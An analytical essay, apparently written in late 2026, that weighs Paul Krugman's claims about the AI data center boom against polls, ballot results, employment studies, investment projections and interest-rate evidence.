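The word "NIMBY" usually implies some hypocrisy, since a NIMBY wants a project's benefits but wants it built near other people. Someone who would object to a data center anywhere isn't hypocritical in that way.

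Lundry reports that in a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, 40 percent opposed data centers nationally, 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey, and 65 percent opposed them in their own town. If we assume that nearly everyone who opposed them nationally also opposed a local one, about three-fifths of the local opponents objected to data centers everywhere. The other two-fifths either accepted them elsewhere or had no firm view of them nationally. So Krugman's word fits a large minority of local opponents in New Jersey.

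That agrees with the Milltown poll, in which few opponents lived near a data center. But Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks direct experience is becoming more important. She told Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, that many Americans were now judging data centers by what it is like to live near one. Both can be true if neighbors' accounts reach people who live elsewhere, and a recording of a data center's loud hum can reach millions of them.

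Talking Points Memo's *It's the AI Economy … We're Just Living In It* offers a different explanation for why a general grievance becomes a zoning dispute. It attributes much of the anger to a sense that technology oligarchs run the world and everyone else just lives in it. People can't vote on that, but they can ask a town or county council to reject a data center, and the chance is "irresistible" because they have so few others. On this account, resentment about power, Krugman's fifth explanation from June, drives the local opposition to data centers.

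That is plausible, but it is a commentator's interpretation of other people's motives. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, share the concern about power but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They worry that the focus on data centers distracts people from AI companies' political and financial influence. If they are right, a town could win its zoning fight and those companies would remain about as powerful as before.

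### The case for data centers

Defenders of data centers mostly argue that they benefit local communities. According to Trapnell, the usual claimed benefits are jobs, investment, new infrastructure and property tax revenue. At the end of August, Trump promised "far lower taxes and jobs all over the place" for communities that accept data centers and warned that the rest would end up "backwards and poor", as quoted in Axios' *Let data reign* (2026).

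The industry has tried to be more tactful. Build American AI, an advocacy group linked to a pro-AI political fund, had $50 million to spend on defending data centers, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. It emphasized jobs, lower taxes and the prospect of an industrial revival. OpenAI was making a similar economic case to state and local officials. Some of these claims are likely to be true in some towns. But a data center can pay a lot of property tax while employing few permanent staff, so a county treasurer and an unemployed electrician might reasonably disagree about it.

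In June the Republicans who lead the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the administration to investigate whether China was involved in the opposition to data centers, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in a column that mocked the idea. The conservative Washington Examiner's *Blaming China won't save the Republican Party from an anti-AI voter revolt* (2026) was also unconvinced, pointing out that supermajorities of both parties opposed data centers. A foreign campaign could amplify opposition that widespread, but it would struggle to create it.

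The libertarian magazine Reason calls the backlash a "moral panic". The speed of the change in opinion supports that view. Heatmap's measure of opposition rose from 42 to 75 percent in a year, without a comparable increase in noise from the buildings. But many people were learning about data centers for the first time, and people can form a first opinion quickly without panicking.

### The ballot measures

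On November 3, voters in ten states decided local measures on data centers. By Lundry's count, the side that wanted to restrict data centers won 46 of 47. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections, counted 40 of 41 (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*). Much of the gap seems to come from Maine, where Lundry lists seven moratoriums and pauses and Bonatesta lists three. Both list the same measure as the only one that side lost.

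Lundry also sorted the measures by type and averaged the vote for restriction:

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote to restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether to have data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums and pauses | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Rules on process that don't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |
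| A financial guarantee for hyperscale projects seeking a tax break | 1 | 87% |

The exception was one of the rules on process. In Harwood, North Dakota, about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected a requirement for an independent review and a public hearing before the town could approve large industrial projects. Since the text didn't mention data centers, some voters may have thought they were voting against red tape.

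The towns that voted on data centers were apparently no more hostile to them than the rest of the country, even though opponents tend to force votes where they are already strong. Across all 47 measures, 73 percent of roughly 260,000 votes were for restriction. In the NBC News and CBS News exit polls, 76 percent of voters nationally opposed a data center in their community. The questions differ, but the similar figures suggest that other towns would have voted much the same way.

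The results are also evidence against the idea that better publicity would win people over. Build American AI had picked Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin as the first states for its campaign, and supporters of restrictions won every local measure in all three, including 21 in Ohio. We don't know how much the group spent in each town, so we can't tell whether the campaign had no effect or only reduced the margins.

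### Whether it changed who won

Krugman closes by claiming that AI's unpopularity will matter politically. For evidence, he relies on the article about data centers by Christopher Caldwell, a conservative writer. That evidence is narrower than the claim, because a voter could easily object to data centers and still use AI every day.

There had been some earlier signs. After the November 2025 elections, Fortune (2025) credited anger about data centers and electricity bills with helping Democrats to large wins in Virginia and New Jersey. A year later, several prominent candidates ran on the issue and won:

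- In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted by about five points after calling him "the face of data centers in Ohio". According to Lundry, a memo from the Republicans' own Senate campaign committee had reportedly described data centers as an anchor around Husted's neck.
- In Texas, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt approvals of new data centers.
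- Mansoor reports that the Democrats elected governor in Georgia and Ohio had promised moratoriums too, and that critics of data centers flipped House districts in Ohio and South Carolina.

This list doesn't show that data centers decided the election, because Democrats were winning nearly everywhere. Bonatesta reports that by November 5 they had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures and added members in 54 chambers, while Republicans hadn't added members in any. Almost any issue that Democrats campaigned on in 2026 would have a similar list of winners. Brown, for example, might have won without mentioning data centers. He was a former three-term senator who had lost by less than four points in 2024, a much better year for Republicans.

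Polls differed widely on how much the issue mattered to voters. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent said that AI and data centers had been a major or crucial consideration when they chose a candidate for Congress. In an NBC poll before the election, only 3 percent called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country. The exit poll let voters rate every issue as major or crucial, and about 90 percent gave that rating to government corruption and to the cost of living, 74 percent to the war in Iran, and 73 percent to immigration enforcement.

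An experiment shows how much the wording of the question matters. The polling firm TrueDot.ai surveyed 1,952 registered voters just before the election and split them at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33 percent reported an influence. OpenAI paid for the survey and would presumably prefer the lower number, but the random split makes the 24-point gap hard to dismiss. Many people will say an issue had some influence when a pollster asks how much it mattered, but will say it had none when first asked whether it mattered at all.

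CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says that opposition benefited Democrats, since most people who opposed a local data center voted for them. But 87 percent of Democrats were opposed, and nearly all of them would have voted Democratic anyway. Sixty-two percent of Republicans were also opposed, and most of them still voted for Republicans. The issue could help a Democrat win only if it made some people switch parties or brought out some who would have stayed home. An exit poll that records only opinions and votes can't identify those people.

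A small share of voters changing sides could decide a close race. If one voter in a hundred had switched from the Republican to the Democrat over data centers, the margin would have shifted by two points, though that wouldn't have been enough on its own to elect Brown.

Advocates on both sides of the issue have claimed a bigger effect. Climate Power, a climate advocacy group, commissioned an exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center issue* (2026). The poll measured which party voters preferred on the issue, in a year when they preferred Democrats on many issues. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), written by a defender of data centers, also argues that an electorate hostile to them punished Trump and his party. But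 it concedes that Republicans were unpopular on just about everything, and that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't.

The finding about advertising is the nearest thing to a proper comparison, and it goes against Krugman, but it is weak evidence. Democrats in difficult districts may have been more likely to run those ads, in which case they would have done worse whatever they aired. Reason suggests another explanation, that Democrats gained little by attacking data centers because so many Republicans had also turned against them. A better test would be to compare similar precincts with and without a proposed data center and see whether those with one swung more to Democrats.

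Opposition to data centers is also hard to separate from concern about the cost of living. In TrueDot's survey, 23 percent named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centers, ahead of harms from AI and strain on the power grid, at 15 percent each, and water use, at 13 percent. Someone angry about a power bill might tell one pollster that the issue was data centers and another that it was the cost of living. Lundry concludes that 2026 was an "affordability election" in which data centers were the part voters could see. If so, the results support Krugman's view that ordinary people feel they are paying for the boom, but they are much weaker evidence of how many votes the Republicans lost because of AI itself.

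Local opposition to data centers had its clearest political effect on what candidates were willing to promise. Three large states elected governors who had pledged to pause construction, and in Wisconsin it was the Republican who attacked data centers. When candidates on both sides take the popular position, voters who care about the issue have less reason to choose between them, so it can have no visible effect on the results.

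## How many jobs the AI boom creates

Politicians who defend data centers promise jobs, but Krugman argues that hardly any are coming. He even claims that corporations have never spent so much money to create so few jobs. He may well be right, since the railroads needed huge track crews and then, for generations, conductors and station staff. But he gives no employment figures for earlier investment booms, and his chart of them shows only how much companies spent.

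The claim also covers both building data centers and running them. Construction crews leave when a data center opens, and a much smaller staff runs it for as long as it operates. Krugman offers a chart for each kind of work, but neither measures exactly what he needs.

### The people who run data centers

Krugman describes data centers as "banks of blinking servers" with hardly any workers, and the research supports him on this. A single hyperscale campus typically costs $500 million to $2 billion and employs 50 to 200 people to run it, according to *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026). That is about $10 million of investment per permanent job at both ends of the range. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) points out that a traditional factory that costs as much would probably employ more people.

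The employment chart adds less to this than it seems to. Its category had 466,100 jobs in May 2026, slightly fewer than the 467,500 it had in January, according to *All Employees, Computing Infrastructure Providers, Data Processing, Web Hosting, and Related Services* (2026), a page in FRED, the data library of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. FRED's figures without seasonal adjustment show a steeper fall over the winter, from 478,300 in November 2025 to 461,200 in March. So the category was shrinking, or at best flat, while companies were building data centers at record speed.

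Most workers in the Bureau of Labor Statistics category *Data Processing, Hosting, and Related Services* may have little to do with AI. The category covers any establishment that provides infrastructure for hosting or data processing, including firms that host ordinary websites or process other companies' records. If 100 new data center campuses opened with 50 to 200 workers each, they would add 5,000 to 20,000 jobs, or about 1 to 4 percent of the category. Layoffs at web hosts could easily hide that increase. The category also leaves out some people who work in data centers every day, because the bureau counts a guard or electrician employed by an outside contractor in the contractor's industry.

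Changes in classification can move the figures too. Hicks, in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, notes that the category gained 256,000 jobs after 2010 while wired telecommunications carriers lost 294,000. He suspects many of these were the same people doing similar work under a different industry code. Changes in the category's total, including the fall since November 2022, therefore don't establish whether data centers are creating jobs. The staffing figures for individual campuses are much better evidence for Krugman's point.

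### The flat line in construction spending

Krugman's evidence on building work is that nonresidential construction spending has been flat under Trump. He attributes its rapid rise under Biden largely to that administration's promotion of clean energy.

Total construction can stay flat while one kind of building booms and another slumps. Wolf Street's *Construction Spending on Data Centers, Factories, Powerplants, and Office Buildings* puts 2025 spending at $41 billion for data centers and $220 billion for factories. Data center spending had more than quadrupled in five years, from about $9 billion, but a drop of less than a fifth in factory spending would still have offset all $41 billion.

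Something similar was still happening in the autumn of 2026, when *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing* (Obando, 2026) quoted Ken Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors of America, a trade association, as saying that other construction projects were "being held back". Whether data centers are holding them back depends on interest rates and competition for materials. The answer doesn't affect a count of the jobs at data center sites, because a worker who wires a data center has a job even if a factory elsewhere has been delayed.

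The chart is in current dollars, so it also reflects changes in construction prices. According to Wolf Street, nonresidential construction prices jumped 34 percent in 2021 and 2022, leveled off from early 2023 to mid-2025, and then began to climb again. Over the five years to 2025 they rose 41 percent. Adjusted for those increases, factory construction still roughly doubled between 2020 and 2025, and data center construction roughly tripled. But the chart overstates the growth in building during Biden's first two years, and flat spending after mid-2025 meant less building because prices were rising again.

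The spending figures support Krugman on one point. He measures the AI boom in trillions of dollars, but it produced only $41 billion of data center construction in 2025, too little to lift the national total. The figures don't measure how many people that construction employed.

### What construction employment shows

Noah Smith, an economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion and generally admires Krugman, objects in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (2026) that construction jobs should be measured by employment rather than spending. Construction employment has risen since late 2022, in number and as a percentage of the workforce. He adds that the trades that data centers need have gained the most, and that construction workers' real wages have also risen, all while the government was deporting some of the workforce.

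The latest official figures support him on the direction. Construction had 8,367,000 jobs in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 124,000 (1.5 percent) more than a year earlier. Its share of all jobs rose only slightly, from 5.20 to 5.25 percent, but it accounted for 14 percent of the year's job growth because total employment rose by only 885,000.

The breakdown is more informative than the total. The table compares the same month in both years, in thousands of jobs, using unadjusted figures, which give a slightly smaller overall gain of 112,000.

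| Part of the construction industry | October 2025 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonresidential specialty trades | 2,901.8 | 3,005.7 | +103.9 |
| Nonresidential building | 928.3 | 958.3 | +30.0 |
| Heavy and civil engineering | 1,237.0 | 1,263.1 | +26.1 |
| Residential building | 939.1 | 934.3 | −4.8 |
| Residential specialty trades | 2,406.8 | 2,363.2 | −43.6 |

Specialty trade contractors include electricians, plumbers, and heating and cooling installers. Those who work on nonresidential projects gained more jobs than the rest of the industry combined, while those who work on housing lost more than 40,000. We would expect this pattern if the AI boom were creating work for builders. But factories, hospitals and power plants need electricians too, so the table can't show how many of the new jobs were at data centers.

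### How much of the rise came from data centers

Smith's starting date makes the data center boom look more important than it was. He measures from late 2022, but Krugman's chart shows investment in information technology taking off only in late 2024. Construction employment grew by just 14,000 between December 2024 and December 2025, to 8,303,000, according to the figures that the Bureau of Labor Statistics first published for December 2025. Most of the increase between late 2022 and the end of 2025 must therefore have come before the surge in investment.

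Much of that earlier growth more likely came from factory building, such as the semiconductor plants that followed the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. In *Where the CHIPS Fall*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston paper, Wu and Liu found large employment gains in Maricopa County, Arizona, which had about $300 billion in commitments under the act. Few of those gains were in manufacturing itself. A national chart that begins in 2022 combines jobs from projects like these with jobs from data centers.

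The flat total for 2025 also combines a gain of about 36,000 jobs in nonresidential specialty trades with a loss of about 37,000 in residential ones. Smith thinks deportations probably explain the pause. He says that 13 percent of construction workers are undocumented, and that when a crew loses some of its members, native-born colleagues can lose their jobs too. Deportations could have contributed to the losses in housing, but high mortgage rates would also have reduced homebuilding, and the payroll figures can't separate the two effects. Either way, the weakness was mostly outside the part of the industry that builds data centers, so the industry total Smith relies on understates the growth in the trades those projects need.

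Smith cites the most direct estimate of jobs from the boom, which comes from the investment bank Goldman Sachs. In March, Joseph Briggs, who co-leads the bank's global economics team, said in its *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) that construction jobs exposed to the data center buildout had increased by 216,000 since 2022. Fortune (2026) reported that the bank's figure was 212,000 by the end of May, with about 9,000 new jobs a month. At that rate the total should have risen between March and May, so the bank had presumably revised its data or its method.

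Goldman's estimate of 212,000 extra workers covers "exposed" trades, meaning electrical contractors, heating and cooling specialists, and people who build utilities and commercial buildings. Some of them were working on chip factories. A rough comparison with spending also suggests the estimate is high. Annual data center construction was about $32 billion higher in 2025 than in 2020, which is only about $150,000 per extra worker, and that has to cover concrete, steel and cooling equipment as well as wages. The comparison is a little unfair to Goldman, because spending kept rising in 2026 and the estimate includes utility construction, but it is still safer to treat 212,000 as near the top of the plausible range.

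More recent growth fits the Goldman estimate better. Nonresidential construction, including civil engineering, gained about 13,000 jobs a month in the year to October 2026. If Goldman's 9,000 a month held through that year, data centers and the power projects connected to them would account for about two-thirds of the gain.

### Pay, and who gets the work

Smith's evidence on wages has a similar problem with its starting date. He starts in mid-2022, when inflation was at its peak and pay had fallen behind prices, so real wage growth measured from then looks better for most workers. Comparing construction workers with other workers avoids this problem because they all face the same consumer prices. Hourly pay in construction rose 4.3 percent over the year to September 2026, according to the Associated General Contractors of America's *Contractors Add 11,000 Jobs in September, Construction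 Unemployment Rate Drops to 3.5%* (2026). Average hourly earnings across the private sector rose 3.1 percent in the year to August, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation* (2026). The months don't quite match, but construction workers' pay seems to have risen faster than other workers' pay.

Data center construction pays particularly well. Paoli (2025), in *Construction workers are earning up to 30% more*, describes some workers on these projects with six-figure salaries, though the 30 percent in the title is the top of the range. In *Skilled Trade Workers Are Earning More in America’s AI Data Center Hotspots*, the payroll company Gusto compares seven trades in counties with a lot of AI data center construction with the same trades in all other counties. Pay was higher in the data center counties, and hiring was stronger in many of the trades, but Gusto concedes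 that it can't prove data centers were the cause. Developers may have chosen places where electricians were already well paid.

The gains reach a small part of the industry. In October, 88 percent of contractors had no data center work under contract, and their prospects were getting worse, according to the economist Anirban Basu, quoted in *Construction backlog growth streak snapped in October* (Obando, 2026). Only half of metropolitan areas had added construction jobs over the previous year, and *One-Half of Metro Areas Add Construction Jobs Over the Past 12 Months* (Associated General Contractors of America, 2026) lists the Atlanta area as losing the most. Atlanta is among the country's biggest data center markets, so even a lot of data center work may not offset a slump in other construction.

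Few construction workers are available to fill new jobs. Contractor Magazine's *Construction Employment Dips by 3,000 in October* (2026) reports that construction unemployment was 3.6 percent in October, below the 4.1 percent rate for all industries. By September, the number of jobseekers with construction experience had fallen sharply. A contractor who needs 200 electricians for a data center will therefore hire many of them away from other projects. Those electricians benefit if the pay is better, but their moves don't increase the number of people with jobs.

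### Counties with and without data centers

National figures can't show what would have happened without the boom. Researchers have tried to work that out locally by comparing counties that got a data center with counties that didn't.

The projections that towns see beforehand usually come from a different method, the input-output model. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains that the model starts with the jobs at the site, adds jobs at suppliers, and then adds the jobs supported by all these workers' spending. The total can be several times the number of jobs at the site. Hicks objects that the method counts gross jobs, because it assumes that every position at a data center is an extra job for the region. If a data center hires a technician from a local telephone company that never fills the vacancy, the model still counts one job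 created.

Comparing counties can catch that kind of loss, but companies choose sites with good power supplies, fiber connections and land, and such places tend to be growing anyway. A researcher who ignores this will credit data centers with jobs that would have come without them.

In the May 2026 version of their paper, Bahar and Wright studied 93 counties that had received their first large data center since 2008. They compared each with a weighted average of counties that had none, choosing the weights so that earlier employment followed the same path in both. Six years after the first opening, private employment was 4 to 5 percent higher in the counties with data centers. That meant about 4,400 more jobs in the median county, 700 of them in construction.

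Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* revises its authors' earlier findings, using a larger set of about 1,500 facilities and a stricter comparison. It compares counties that got a data center with counties where a developer announced one and then canceled it. Both groups had passed a developer's screening, so they should resemble each other more closely. Over the first decade, employment rose by 56 percent in data processing and 43 percent in telecommunications. Because few people worked in these industries to begin with, those increases come to roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages didn't change.

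The new estimate is close to the number of people who run a campus. That makes sense if most of the new data-processing workers are the operator's own staff, as *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) concluded from the earlier data. The revised comparison has only 52 canceled projects, and some developers may have canceled because the local economy or power supply had become less promising. In that case, the comparison would make data centers look better than they are.

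Other researchers estimate larger effects. Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, compared the change in employment after a county's first data center opened with the change in similar counties that had none. Employment was 0.9 percent higher in the first three years and about 3.5 percent higher in the longer term. The gain was 4.1 percent in metropolitan counties and negligible in less populous ones, which have fewer contractors, suppliers and skilled workers to take on the extra business. But earlier growth can look like an effect of the data center in this kind of comparison, and Bahar and Wright's estimate shrank when they used canceled projects for comparison instead.

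Alvarez and colleagues make the same criticism of Yue and Zeng and take a different approach. They looked for reasons a county might attract data centers that had nothing to do with its recent economy. Their first version used how close the county was to an old long-distance fiber line and its share of the country's urban college population in 1980. They predicted where data centers would expand between 1995 and 2020 by combining these two measures with the growth of data centers in China and the rest of the world, which no American county could have caused. Places with more predicted growth ended up with more jobs. Construction employment responded most strongly in the early years and much less later.

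These estimates are fragile. When the researchers compared counties only with others in the same state, the effect on total employment fell by a third and was no longer statistically significant, and the effect on construction employment almost disappeared. A simpler measure, whether or not a county had a data center, implausibly suggested that having one raised employment by nearly a fifth. A likely reason is that places with many college-educated city dwellers in 1980 prospered for reasons unrelated to data centers. The researchers later replaced both factors with others, such as terrain that made it cheap to lay long-distance fiber. In the version by Alvarez and colleagues that uses the new factors, the employment gains remain, and construction gains are again stronger in the short run.

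Hicks's study of Texas, which reached the most skeptical conclusions of the four, used quarterly data for all 254 counties from 2000 to 2024. He found no statistically significant increase in data-processing or other information jobs when a data center opened. He did find about 195 extra jobs in nonresidential building construction per opening, although a second method didn't confirm that increase.

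Together, the studies suggest that a typical county is more likely to gain a few hundred lasting jobs than thousands. Larger gains are least likely in rural counties, where many of the new campuses are going. But the studies mostly cover older, smaller facilities, because the data in three of the four end in 2024 or earlier. A campus that takes thousands of people to build could have a bigger local effect, at least for a few years.

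### Temporary jobs and permanent jobs

Smith is closer to the truth about construction jobs than Krugman, who writes that hardly any jobs are being created "even in the short run". If Goldman's figure of 9,000 jobs a month is right, data center construction accounted for about an eighth of the country's net job growth in the year to October 2026. The true share is probably lower, because the figure includes some work on other projects and some people who would have been building something else. But hiring was so weak in most other industries that even half as many jobs would have been noticeable. Still, 212,000 jobs is only about one in every 750 American jobs.

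The evidence on permanent jobs strongly supports Krugman. The government-backed atlas that Bahar and Wright used lists 1,242 data centers in the United States. If each had 200 permanent workers, the high end of their range for an entire hyperscale campus, the total would be about 248,000; with 50 each, it would be about 62,000. Many of these data centers are small or share a campus, and many existed before ChatGPT, so the permanent jobs that the AI boom has added are a fraction of either number.

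The number of operators depends on how many data centers are operating, while the number of builders depends on how many are being built. Meta says that 500 people will work at its Louisiana site once it is complete, Salon (2026) reports, compared with the 5,000 who are building it. Those builders can move to another site when they finish, but only if companies keep starting new ones.

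## Investment, interest rates and crowding out

How long construction crews stay in work depends on how much companies continue to spend on AI, and Krugman relies on a projection of that spending through 2032. He also blames the spending for much of the recent rise in interest rates. If he is right, the title of his column understates the harm, because a boom that makes loans more expensive and crowds out other investment leaves people who get nothing from AI worse off than before.

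### The $10 trillion projection

Krugman takes his figures on the size of the boom from Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026), a paper for a Brookings conference in September, starts with the cost of a typical campus for training AI models. The campus draws 200 megawatts, about as much electricity as 170,000 households use. Cooling and other overheads take a sixth of that, which leaves enough power for about 1,170 racks of Nvidia processors at $4 million each. With the other equipment, the computing hardware costs $5.6 billion. The building adds $2.2 billion and the extra power infrastructure $0.4 billion, for a total of $8.2 billion, about two-thirds of it for hardware. Five such campuses would use a gigawatt and cost about $41 billion.

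He then estimates that companies will complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and another 118 later. At $41 billion each, the 183 gigawatts would cost $7.5 trillion. His total for 2025 to 2032 is $10.3 trillion, so the other $2.8 trillion is presumably early spending on campuses that open after 2032. The $10.3 trillion averages about $1.3 trillion a year, or 3.63 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). By comparison, the March draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper put railroad investment at 2.4 percent of GDP between 1865 and 1890, the interstate highways at 1.6 percent, and the telecommunications boom around 2000 at 0.8 percent.

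Van Nieuwerburgh's figure for the cost of a campus was the same in March and September, but the total has changed a lot between versions. The latest version is his National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, dated October 5.

| Version | Capacity | Total investment | Average share of GDP, 2025–2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | 200 GW | $8.2 trillion | 2.8% |
| September 2026, Brookings | 183 GW by 2032, plus part of the cost of 118 GW finished later | $10.3 trillion | 3.63% |
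| October 2026, working paper | 188 GW by 2032 | nearly $9 trillion | 3.2% |

Most of this money is still a projection. The five largest hyperscalers' combined capital expenditure was about $97 billion in 2020 and had passed $400 billion a year by 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026. Even if we count all of that as American AI investment, which is generous because these companies also build abroad and buy other things, about $9 trillion of the $10.3 trillion would remain to be spent, or around $1.5 trillion a year for six years.

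Construction would have to speed up even more sharply. Companies spent $41 billion on data center construction in 2025. At Van Nieuwerburgh's building cost of $11 million per megawatt, that pays for less than 4 gigawatts. Finishing 183 gigawatts in eight years would require about 23 gigawatts a year, roughly six times as much. The official construction figures may leave out some of the electrical and cooling equipment that he counts as part of the building, so the gap could be smaller, though still wide.

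In *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast*, the economist Shane Greenstein (2026) criticizes people for treating this paper's projection as a prediction. He says Van Nieuwerburgh needed a scenario to study how companies would finance a huge buildout, and based it on a consulting firm's data on thousands of planned and actual projects. A forecast, Greenstein argues, would also have to allow for rising prices, bottlenecks and politics. He takes his main figures from the October version and treats the drop from more than $10 trillion as another reason not to rely on any single draft. He doesn't dispute the cost of a campus.

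Greenstein thinks companies could plausibly build half of what the scenario implies. That would average 1.6 percent of GDP, the same as the interstate highways and well below the railroads, so Krugman could no longer call this the biggest investment boom in American history. But half may be too low, because Goldman Sachs puts AI investment in 2026 at about $600 billion, or 2 percent of GDP, according to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026). Unless Goldman is counting things that Greenstein leaves out, AI investment would soon have to fall as a share of GDP to average 1.6 percent.

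This doesn't affect Krugman's claim about interest rates in 2026, which depends on what companies are spending and borrowing now, but it matters for his later estimate of lost jobs.

### How AI spending could raise other people's interest rates

Economists usually discuss crowding out as an effect of government borrowing. Krugman (2026), in *AI Versus Everything Else*, a post from October 6, argues that a surge in private spending can do the same thing. The process works roughly like this:

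1. A company wants to build more data centers than it can pay for out of its earnings, so it borrows.
2. If the economy is near full employment, other borrowers are already using the available credit. The company has to offer lenders a higher rate to get the money.
3. Lenders then want a higher rate from everyone else too, since they could lend to the AI company instead.
4. Some projects that would have paid for themselves at the old rate no longer do. A developer drops an apartment building, or a manufacturer puts off a new plant.

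Companies have begun to borrow on the scale this requires. *Financing the AI boom*, a January 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees 2026), described the move from cash to debt. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure to exceed their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. But investment can cause crowding out even without borrowing. When Microsoft spends its profits on chips, it has less money to keep in bonds or pay out to shareholders, who might have lent it to someone else.

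The condition in step 2 matters more. Krugman notes that when many people are out of work, extra spending can encourage other investment, because businesses expand when they have more customers. He presumably saw the AI boom this way in October 2025, when he credited it with keeping the country out of a recession. But unemployment wasn't much higher then than it was a year later, so he needs another reason to think the economy had left that situation. Higher inflation is the obvious candidate, since it suggests that demand is outrunning what the economy can supply.

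AI can also raise interest rates through the Federal Reserve, which increases short-term rates to fight inflation. In an article on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026), economists estimate that the major AI firms committed about $300 billion to capital investment in 2025 and find that AI demand has been pushing up the prices of inputs such as memory chips for two years. The economist Neil Dutta told Fortune (2025) that AI also affects rates less directly, because investors reward companies for announcing more AI spending, the rise in share prices loosens financial conditions, and the Fed keeps rates higher than it otherwise would.

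Higher interest rates don't seem to deter AI companies very much. *The AI boom doesn’t answer to the Fed* (Hoffman, 2026) describes them continuing to borrow as rates rose. *Juros mais altos nos EUA não freiam boom da IA* (Smith and Casselman, 2026), a Portuguese translation of the New York Times article that Krugman cites, reports that higher rates are squeezing households and other businesses but have done little to curb AI investment.

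Krugman's explanation is that AI chips lose their value quickly, so interest is a small part of the cost of owning them. Suppose a chip loses a fifth of its value each year and a building loses 2 percent. At an interest rate of 5 percent, owning the chip costs 25 percent of its price a year and owning the building costs 7 percent. If the rate rises to 6 percent, the annual cost of the chip rises by 4 percent and that of the building by 14 percent, so the building's developer is much more likely to give up the project than the chip's buyer is to cancel the purchase.

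In 金融界's *美联储最怕的事发生了* (2026), a Chinese report on the same problem, Ajay Rajadhyaksha of Barclays explains that if a large part of the economy doesn't respond to higher interest rates, the Fed has to hurt the parts that do, above all housing, to bring inflation down. Estrada's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh’s warning to AI investors* (2026), however, reports Warsh's view that the AI boom isn't immune to higher borrowing costs, at a time when investors were growing choosier about which projects to finance.

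### What raised rates in 2026

Krugman became more confident about the cause within days. On September 27, in *Booms, Bombs and Bonds* (2026), a primer that his column links to, he called AI investment his "best guess" as the main cause and admitted to "some doubts". Three days later, the column stated AI's "major role" as fact. On October 4, in *Who Dropped the Bonds?* (2026), he thought AI was likely the biggest source of the surge, and by October 6 he described that primer as an argument that AI was the main cause.

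Krugman argues partly by elimination. He finds that the evidence doesn't support two common explanations for rising borrowing costs, fear of a US government default and fear of runaway inflation. Talking Points Memo reports that he also doubts that lost confidence in Trump's management of the economy is the main reason, because borrowing costs were rising in other countries as well. Capital moves across borders, so American companies that borrow enormous sums could push up rates elsewhere.

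But an oil shock would also raise rates in many countries, and one had just occurred. Krugman himself dates the jump in rates from the start of the war with Iran. Government borrowing costs reached multi-decade highs around the world when talks between the United States and Iran collapsed in August (Randall, 2026, *Global bond selloff drives borrowing costs to multi-decade highs*). In September, as the war restricted oil supplies, the yield on the ten-year Treasury bond, the US government's benchmark borrowing rate, passed 5 percent for the first time since 2023 (Ma, 2026, *Spiking oil prices jolt U.S. bond yields past 5%*). These moves closely followed war news, so it is hard to treat the war as a minor cause.

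Krugman argues that AI had already created the demand for funds, and that the war triggered the rise in rates by making investors rethink what the Fed would do. He also saw signs that investors were selling bonds to reduce their own debts, which would have pushed rates up further. This is reasonable as economics, because an oil shock usually fades within a few years and so shouldn't by itself add much to the cost of borrowing for ten or thirty. However, the explanation is difficult to disprove, because a slow cause with a sudden trigger looks much the same as the trigger acting alone.

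Investors were thinking about inflation. CBS News' *Why the bond market is freaking out* attributes the September selloff to fears that rising prices would force the Fed to raise rates. The ten-year yield was still 5.06 percent in early December, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Climbs to 5.06%, Resetting Borrowing Costs* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Yield Hits 5.07% as Nvidia Gains Fade After Hours* (2026) reports that, at about the same time, oil cost nearly $96 a barrel and traders expected at least three Fed rate increases by the end of 2027. Krugman can reject *runaway* inflation as a cause and still accept that ordinary inflation, and the Fed's likely response to it, raised long-term rates. AI demand is also raising some prices, so inflation isn't wholly separate from the AI boom.

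Government deficits are another possible cause of the jump in interest rates. Federal debt is above 100 percent of GDP, Ma reports, and higher rates increase the interest on it, which leads to more borrowing. Large deficits make crowding out worse because the Treasury and the hyperscalers are competing for the same money. But the government had been running large deficits for years before 2026, so they explain a high level of rates better than a sudden jump.

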